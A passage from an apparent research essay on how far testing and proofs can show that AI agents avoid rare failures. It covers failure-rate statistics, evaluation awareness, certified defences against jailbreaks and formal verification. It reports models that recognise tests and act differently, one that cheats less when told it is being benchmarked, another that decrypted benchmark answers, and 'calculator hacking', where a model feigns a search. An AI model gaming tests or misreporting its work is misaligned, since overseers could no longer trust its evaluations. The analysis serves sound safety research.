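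Kaur cautions that this approximation can be rather too harsh on clean results. The beta-binomial model, which represents the clusters directly by letting each template have its own failure rate, gives about 600 a day from the same figures. Either way, the testers would have done better to write more templates and fewer versions of each. They also need to publish an estimate of ρ, or at least the number of templates. Kaur found that none of the nine public disclosures she reviewed reported how far results depended on one another.

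### Claims that a capability is absent

Companies often claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as helping someone build a weapon. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026) test such claims statistically by checking whether the model succeeds less often than a stated threshold. They applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For example, a company that runs 100 trials and sees no successes can't conclude that the success rate is below 1%, because 100 clean trials only support a limit of about 3%.

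A test can also be too small to show that a good agent meets the required limit. An agent is likely to get a clean result only if it is considerably better than the limit. With three million tests and a limit of one failure in a million, an agent that really fails once in two million tasks gets a clean result only 22% of the time. One that fails once in ten million gets it 74% of the time. A developer whose agent is only slightly better than required should plan for more tests and allow for some failures.

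An evaluator who tests for many capabilities at once needs stronger evidence to clear each one. If twenty dangerous capabilities are all exactly at their limits and the evaluator tests each at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 64%. The simplest remedy, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include, is the Bonferroni correction. It divides the permitted 5% error among the twenty tests, so each needs about 6 ÷ *p* clean trials instead of 3 ÷ *p*.

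They also offer a *sequential test*, in which the evaluator checks the evidence after each trial and stops once it crosses a threshold fixed in advance. When the capability is absent, their test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average.

Without such a rule, stopping at the first clean result can mislead readers. Suppose a developer wants 3,000 clean tests in a row, and after every deletion patches the agent and starts counting again. If the patches do nothing and the agent still fails once in a thousand tasks, each new run of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of coming out clean. After 14 runs, the developer is more likely than not to have a clean one, and a release document that describes only that run will look excellent. A patch may have worked, but readers can't judge that unless the developer also reports the earlier runs.

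*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) lets auditors choose each test in light of earlier results and stop whenever they like. The method tests two opposing claims, that the system has no failure modes and that the auditor will find one. The auditor rejects the first claim when a running measure of the evidence against it passes a set threshold, which is 20 if the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The system fails if the first claim is rejected and passes if the second is, and the audit is inconclusive if neither is. Because a pass concerns only what this auditor would find, it is worth more when the auditor has a good record on positive controls.

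### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers in other fields faced the same problem much earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail about once every ten billion hours, so engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years on average to see the first failure.

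They also examined a possible shortcut: tracking how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolating. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood likewise concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds.

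Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the calculation for self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, so showing the same for injuries would take only 3.9 million injury-free miles, or about two months for the same fleet.

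These are the easy versions of the question, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Estimating a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take more than 11 billion miles, which the same fleet would need about 500 years to drive. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, criticizes the report for citing neither Butler and Finelli nor similar work by Littlewood and Strigini, although both preceded it by more than two decades.

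These conclusions don't apply directly to many AI agents, because cars and flight computers have to be tested in real time and each extra copy is expensive, while many agents don't have these limits. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If engineers test one copy and each input takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a first failure is about 1.1 million years for a system that takes ten inputs a second in use, but about 16 months for one that takes one input a day. They set the exception aside because flight-control systems take ten or more inputs a second.

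### Are rare failures still out of reach?

Kaur says that no benchmark of feasible size can certify failure rates below a certain threshold, and puts the limit of feasibility at 100,000 trials. That limit is now far too low for short tasks.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, a newer model did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question (quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*), a price at which 100,000 trials cost $40.

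For a failure that happens once in a million tasks, or once a day for the record-deleting agent, Kaur's formula implies that about 4.6 million clean trials would cut the odds of a bad system tenfold. At $0.0004 each, those trials would cost about $1,800. Meeting the stricter standard, for a wrong release that is 100 times as bad as a delay, would take twice as many trials and cost about $3,700. A developer that spends billions on a system can afford either amount.

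Answering one exam question is a much smaller job than cleaning up a customer database, and a developer has to test the model it plans to sell, even if a cheaper one gets the same score. At ten cents a task, the 4.6 million trials would cost $460,000. At $10 a task, they would cost $46 million, which the largest developers could afford but many others could not. Time is less of an obstacle than it was for cars. If each task takes ten minutes, 10,000 copies of the agent running at once could finish them all in just over three days.

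Checking the results may take more work than producing them, as Butler and Finelli warned about conventional software. A person who spent one minute on each of 4.6 million tasks would need about 38 working years. A program can compare the database before and after each task, but somebody has to specify which records the agent should have deleted. The program will also make mistakes. If it wrongly flags one acceptable result in 10,000, people will have to review about 460 false alarms to find about five wrongful deletions, if the agent is as bad as feared. If it misses a fifth of wrongful deletions at random, the testers can compensate by running 25% more trials, but extra trials won't help with a kind of deletion that the program never recognises.

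The developer also needs 4.6 million tasks that differ from one another and resemble real work. Customers would submit that many in five days, but before release the only customers are those of an earlier version or a small trial. Another model could write the tasks cheaply. But if it worked from 400 templates, and all versions of a template succeeded or failed together, the 4.6 million trials would provide only as much evidence as 400 independent ones. A clean result would then be compatible with about 7,500 wrongful deletions a day.

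## Do test results carry over to real use?

Test results measure how a model performed on the tasks that testers ran, but developers want to know how it will perform on customers' tasks, which are far more numerous and often of a different kind. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

The rule of three gives an upper bound on how common a failure can be if it never occurred in testing, but it doesn't account for near misses. A task on which the agent almost deleted the wrong record counts as one test without a failure, the same as a task on which it never would have.

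Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to forecast failures that testing did not show. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model produces the bad behaviour when it receives that query. A query that the model nearly always refuses may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 instead of zero. The method has four steps:

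1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test set.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*).
3. Plot each score against the logarithm of its rarity, meaning the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

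Suppose testers try 1,000 tasks on the record-deleting agent. The most dangerous task (one in 1,000) leads to a wrongful deletion with probability 10^−4, and the tenth most dangerous (one in 100) with probability 10^−8. Running each task once would almost certainly produce no wrongful deletions. But the exponent halves as the tasks become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, the probability will be 10^−2 for the worst task in 10,000, 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000 and about 32% for the worst in a million. At a million tasks a day, the agent would then meet roughly one task a day with at least a 32% chance of a wrongful deletion.

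Jones and colleagues tried this on two kinds of behaviour. The first was giving out information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The second was choosing misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, such as answers that favoured seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For the multiple-choice questions, they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

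With 900 test queries and a simulated deployment of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Overall, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

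Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which researchers can calculate from a single pass through the model. A wrongful deletion has no fixed wording and may come after hundreds of steps, so testers would have to run each task many times. Jones and colleagues tried a version of this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting any answer that contained a key term. They correctly forecast 75% of the cases in which the worst query's rate of such answers passed 50% in deployment but not in testing.

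The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking that would have been too expensive. If a forecast is based on 1,000 test tasks, an agent that performs a million tasks a day reaches the limit of what they checked by the end of its first day.

The forecast can also fail well within that range. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested.

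Such errors can occur when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. In their example, one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line describes only the kinds of prompt the testers had. Jones and colleagues generated their misuse queries from standard instructions to a single model, which probably made them more uniform than real ones and easier to forecast.

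Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores are easier to forecast. In a game where a small model guards a password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked 8,064 longer replies from a trained model and found no leaks. They haven't tried the method on models larger than 8 billion parameters.

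Wu and Hilton had earlier tried to estimate tiny probabilities directly in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used very small models, with one to four layers, and asked how often random text would make a model produce a particular token (a word or part of one). They ran each model about four billion times to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

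The most successful approach was *importance sampling*. The tester favours inputs that make the rare event more likely, then gives each result less weight the more its input was favoured. This beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal scores, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest events importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero. Their alternative searches the model's internal states instead of its inputs, and often does better when overestimates and underestimates are treated as equally bad. They too tested their method only on small models.

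Importance sampling has since worked on larger models for the narrower task of estimating how likely a harmful answer is to one given request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal states to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version and corrected for the change. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

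They also measured how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 answers to each, 74.0% had produced at least one. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Researchers have begun to apply such methods to frontier models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of severe resource consumption in two frontier models and ten open-weight ones. Like the other estimates, these apply only to a stated population of prompts.

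### A clean result on the wrong tasks

Suppose the agent misreads every date written with the day first, and deletes the wrong record each time. The testers' templates all put the month first, but 30% of customers' tasks don't:

Testing: 0% of tasks × 100% chance of a wrongful deletion = 0% failure rate
Real use: 30% of tasks × 100% chance of a wrongful deletion = 30% failure rate

Ten million tests without a failure would put a very tight bound on the failure rate for month-first dates, but no bound on the rate for customers.

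To apply a bound from testing to real use, testers need an assumption about how the tasks in each are related. If no kind of task is more than *c* times as common in real use as in testing, the real failure rate is at most *c* times the test rate. With a *c* of 10, for example, 10,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 0.3% instead of 0.03%. In the date example, no value of *c* is large enough, because the tests contained no day-first dates.

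Prompts in published benchmarks differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared the harmful requests in two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chats. She measured similarity using word frequencies and a neural network's representation of each sentence. Prompts within the benchmarks had a similarity of about 0.18 to one another, but only about 0.06 to the real queries. The two benchmarks also differed from each other about as much as they differed from real use, so agreement between them wouldn't show that either was representative.

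This comparison covers only ordinary use. People who write collections of harmful requests don't intend them to resemble everyday chat, and the requests might resemble real attacks quite closely. Kaur makes no claim about whether they do, because she knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

For ordinary use, developers can avoid much of the problem by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with an older model, removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a forecast of how often each will occur in use. After release, the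 same grader counts them in real conversations to check the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where the replay could be compared with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, the replay was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

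For GPT-5.4, the replay did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, mainly because many rates had barely changed. It did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

Its least accurate forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

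Replay cannot show how people will use a feature that the old model lacked. A replay of one million conversations is also unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The OpenAI study left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so a company selling an agent that can delete records would need to replay its own customers' tasks.

Outsiders without private data can replay public conversations instead, though less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

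### When the model recognises the test

Every bound so far assumes that the agent treats a test task as it would treat the same task from a customer. Suppose instead that it recognises 99% of tests and is especially careful in those. Only about 100 of 10,000 clean tests are evidence about how it treats customers, and the 95% bound on its failure rate rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean tests can bound its failure rate with customers.

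In a 2025 paper, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues found that models can often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues used the same kind of measurement on GPT-5.2, showing it complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. For each type of conventional test, the model correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. It mistakenly labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

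A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task, and may not act differently if it does. Researchers often look for *verbalised* awareness, where the model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. Alignment tests check whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Williams and colleagues found verbalised awareness in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of these tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

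*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Developers and evaluators have already had to discard or qualify results because models seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. The company said that the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and that it did not trust the scenarios to represent real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari,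 Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model for the same reason.

Tests of ability can also give distorted results when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, then decrypted the answers.

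The newest system cards report on models' internal states as well as what they write. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour audit. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

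Cheema criticizes the system card for giving little or no indication of how the choices changed. The 43% might be mostly trivial differences, or mostly cases where the model would have done something harmful if it had thought the situation was real. A reader trying to adjust the audit's results needs to know which.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs added a line to the prompt to tell them that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if recognising a test had the same effect on the record-deleting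 agent as the line had on Fable 5.2, the agent's real failure rate would be about five times its test rate.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found instead that all six models it compared handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long agent tasks less well in tests than in similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. A correct description and an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

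These findings may be compatible. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a benchmark, but it also included the fact that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. In the OpenAI study, the models with the largest gaps also guessed the objective wrongly most often. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning it would otherwise respect. Test results can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and a developer can't correct for the gap without measuring it on the model in question.

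### Looking inside the model and making tests more realistic

Models can recognise a test without mentioning it in their output, so researchers also look for signs of recognition in the models' internal states. For each of six open-weight models, Heidari and colleagues compared the internal states when a prompt was presented as coming from a real user and when it was presented as coming from an AI evaluator. They used the difference as a detector, or *probe*, which they then tried on real user messages and on questions from an honesty test.

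Given one test prompt and one real prompt, the probe ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time at each model's best layer, compared with 50% by chance. But a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's readings hardly predicted which answers would show awareness. If a model doesn't mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't recognised it.

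A probe this inaccurate cannot reliably separate recognised tests from unrecognised ones. It may also respond partly to style, because questions from an honesty benchmark read differently from casual chat. Internal states are still useful for experiments. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four models' states towards the "evaluator" side, three of the models mentioned tests more often, which suggests that the probe had picked up something connected to those mentions. Pushing the other way did not consistently reduce the mentions, which were already rare.

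Making tests harder to recognise addresses the problem more directly, and replayed conversations do this clearly better than conventional alignment tests. In the OpenAI study, all three measures of evaluation awareness in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real use. Models verbalised this awareness at least 67 times as often in conventional alignment tests as in real use.

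Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change things outside the conversation. A developer can't run an unreleased agent on customers' live records to find out whether it deletes them. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the outside software, answering each command as the real system would have. They gave that model the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services.

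They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. To check its realism, they showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. Without the extra material, the model picked the simulation as real 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. A developer could use the same approach to replay last month's cleanup tasks on a simulated customer database.

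This works best for situations users already bring to the model. The scenarios Anthropic stopped trusting were about blackmail and murder, which hardly ever come up in ordinary traffic. Testers who want to know what a model would do in such situations still have to invent them, and models are good at recognising invented situations.

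## Can the absence of a failure be proved, or only argued for?

A proof that a failure is absent covers inputs that nobody tried, and a model can't defeat it by recognising a test. Researchers can already prove the absence of some failures in AI systems, but these failures are much narrower than the ones that worry developers most. For the rest, developers have to argue from test results and assumptions.

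### What randomized smoothing proves

Programs that label images have a well-known failure mode: an attacker can change the label by altering an image so slightly that it looks the same to a person. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to rule this out for any small enough change to a given image. The developer makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, has the program label them all and takes the most common label as the answer.

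Suppose the program labels 99% of the noisy copies of a photo "cat". If an attacker alters the photo slightly, the noisy copies of the altered photo will be very hard to tell from those of the original, because the noise is much larger than the alteration. Most of them will still get the label "cat", however the program works inside. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst case. The answer can't change as long as the alteration is smaller than:

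*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

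With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two positions are 2.33 and −2.33, so *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. After an alteration of size 1, at least 63% of the noisy copies would still get the label "cat". At size 1.16, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and the guarantee ends. An alteration of size 1 could change one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

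The guarantee covers every alteration within that radius, including ones nobody has thought of. This is an exception to the rule that testing can't show the absence of a failure. It works because the developer has changed the system so that its answer can't flip abruptly between similar images.

Some testing is still necessary because nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network. If the program labels 300 noisy copies and calls all of them "cat", then by the rule of three, the true share of "cat" labels is at least 99%, with 95% confidence, which gives the radius of 1.16. Labelling 100,000 copies, all "cat", would raise the radius only to about 2.0.

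Smoothing also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best classifier for a radius of 1.0 was right on 57% of images, and both right and certified on 37%. For a radius of 3.0, the share both right and certified was 12%. The guarantee is only that the label stays the same, so a classifier that labels a cat as a dog can still be certified on that image.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover rewording

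Text has no brightness levels, so researchers who adapt smoothing to language models need another way to measure how much an attacker has changed. They usually count characters or tokens, which are a poor guide to meaning. Three character edits turn "delete the archived accounts" into "delete the active accounts", and the record-deleting agent should not treat the two alike. "Could you tidy up the Smiths?" looks nothing like "merge the duplicate accounts for Smith", but a customer might mean the same thing by both. An attacker who rewords a forbidden request, translates it or hides it in a story will usually produce text far outside any radius measured in characters.

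Certified methods for language models have improved, but they haven't solved this problem. SmoothLLM, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, alters random characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least *k* characters have changed. In tests with two kinds of attack, the success rate declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* therefore makes the more realistic assumption that an attack altered this much fails with a stated probability. But that probability comes from known attacks and may not hold for new ones.

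*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that randomly removes parts of the user's text while leaving the developer's instructions intact. On Llama-3 models, it cut the success rate of attacks that use the model's own gradients from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result, and the certificate covers only prompts that differ from the original in a limited number of tokens.

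Conversations are even harder to certify, because an attacker can respond to what the model writes. If a certificate gives a 95% chance that the model stays safe in any one turn, multiplying gives a 60% chance over ten turns and 8% over fifty. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) gets better figures by grouping similar states of a conversation and treating moves between groups separately. In its example of a 20-turn conversation, the guaranteed chance of staying safe rises from 12% to 24%, which is still too low for most developers to release a product.

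In their experiments, Liu and colleagues allowed the attacker five character edits per message. They also tried attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, and all six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed safe more often than the certified figure. But the researchers state that the formal guarantee doesn't extend to such attacks, because these work through meaning. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee safety against the attacks people actually use.

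### A theorem about guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of rules can catch every rewording of an adversarial prompt. The paper appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, described it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". *Guardrails* here include filters, usage policies, safety training and controls in the surrounding software.

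The theorem adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement in mathematics. It assumes that prompts can be of any length and that computing power is unlimited. It represents the guardrails as a checker, which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. It also needs infinitely many forbidden prompts, which is easy to arrange, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt makes a longer forbidden prompt. The proof then runs as follows:

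1. Consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
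3. This search program is very short, since only the number *n* in it ever changes. For large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits.
4. It would therefore output a prompt that no program of its length can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

A second version covers real models, which limit the length of a prompt.

Vassilev's definition of alignment requires a system to process acceptable prompts as well as block undesirable ones. A system that refuses everything is therefore not a counterexample, even though no prompt can get anything harmful out of it. For example, an agent that turned down every task would never delete a record, but it wouldn't count as aligned, and customers would have no reason to buy it.

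The step from the theorem to jailbreaks is the weak part. The checker can't verify a fact about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without using that fact. For example, a policy of blocking every prompt that contains the word "bomb" blocks infinitely many prompts and allows infinitely many others. The theorem applies to this policy too, yet one line of code enforces it so that no prompt evades it.

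The policy people actually want would block requests for help with making bombs, however they are worded. For that policy, the paper's informal argument is more convincing than its proof. The argument is that language is ambiguous and attackers can hide their intent in poems, role-play or pictures made of keyboard symbols. The record of successful jailbreaks supports this argument but does not prove it mathematically.

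Even on the most generous reading, the theorem gives no failure rate. It would hold equally for a system that one prompt in ten defeats and for a system that nobody defeats in its lifetime. It also gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. Vassilev recommends that defenders keep searching for such prompts and updating their guardrails. NIST also recommends limiting the damage and recovering quickly, with the aim of making a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

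### The case for formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of the most dangerous systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees, and that testing alone can't supply them. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody could also plant a trigger in a model that is cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't already know the trigger. The paper compares AI to bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

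Their proposal has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or else an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the record-deleting agent, the world model would describe the database and its backups, and the specification might forbid any permanent deletion that the customer hasn't confirmed. The verifier could check each action the agent proposes and block any it can't prove acceptable, without anyone needing to understand the language model inside the agent.

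*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a popular tool for testing Python programs, makes two main objections. The first is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Checking each action instead of the whole model avoids this problem but not the second, which is that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the real world. The speaker would rather spend that time on threat modelling directly. One proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans, which the speaker estimates would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

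Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. In their example, the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, so a proof about *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Suppose the description of the database is wrong once in a million steps, and each of the agent's tasks takes 100 steps. The proof would then fail to apply to about one task in 10,000, or 100 a day. Most of those tasks would probably go fine anyway, but the proof couldn't rule out a wrongful deletion in any of them.

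They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a fair reply, but explicit assumptions can still be false.

Their remaining argument is that an AI would need an accurate model of the world to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, so such models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because people can't inspect a model buried in a neural network, and an AI can do plenty of harm without an accurate one. For example, the agent can delete the wrong Smith because it has misunderstood the situation.

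### What cheaper proofs change

In 2026, AI made it much easier to prove things about ordinary software. Lean is a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes in *Lean* how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a similar process for cryptographic code already in commercial use.

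This helps developers who want hard limits around a model. The record-deleting agent could send its commands through a small program that allows a permanent deletion only when the customer has confirmed that exact record. An AI prover could plausibly verify such a program, and the proof would hold for any command the language model sent.

It still wouldn't prove that the agent never destroys a record against the customer's wishes. The customer might confirm the deletion of the wrong Smith's record. The agent might replace every field of a record with blanks, which a database treats as an update rather than a deletion. The developer could extend the specification to cover blank fields, but only after someone thinks of that case.

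Verified software can still fail in places its proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes attacking a verified version of zlib with generated inputs. In results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code but revealed two bugs elsewhere. One let an attacker stall the program, and no specification ruled this out. The other was in the *runtime*, the underlying software that Lean programs need in order to run, which the proofs assumed was correct.

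The program that checks the proofs can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean accepted a few lines as a proof of the theorem, whose genuine machine-checked proof is 13 million lines long. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. Checker bugs are a much smaller worry than a bad specification, because one repair protects every later proof, and anyone can recheck old proofs with the repaired version.

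As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in what people chose to prove. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and their assumptions, and wants better tools to help people examine them. The programme has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools for modelling and proof. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers", but Ammann now considers timely international agreement less likely.

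Making proofs easier to produce does little to help when the property to be proved depends on a word like "harmful". Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their situation. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

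### Arguing for safety

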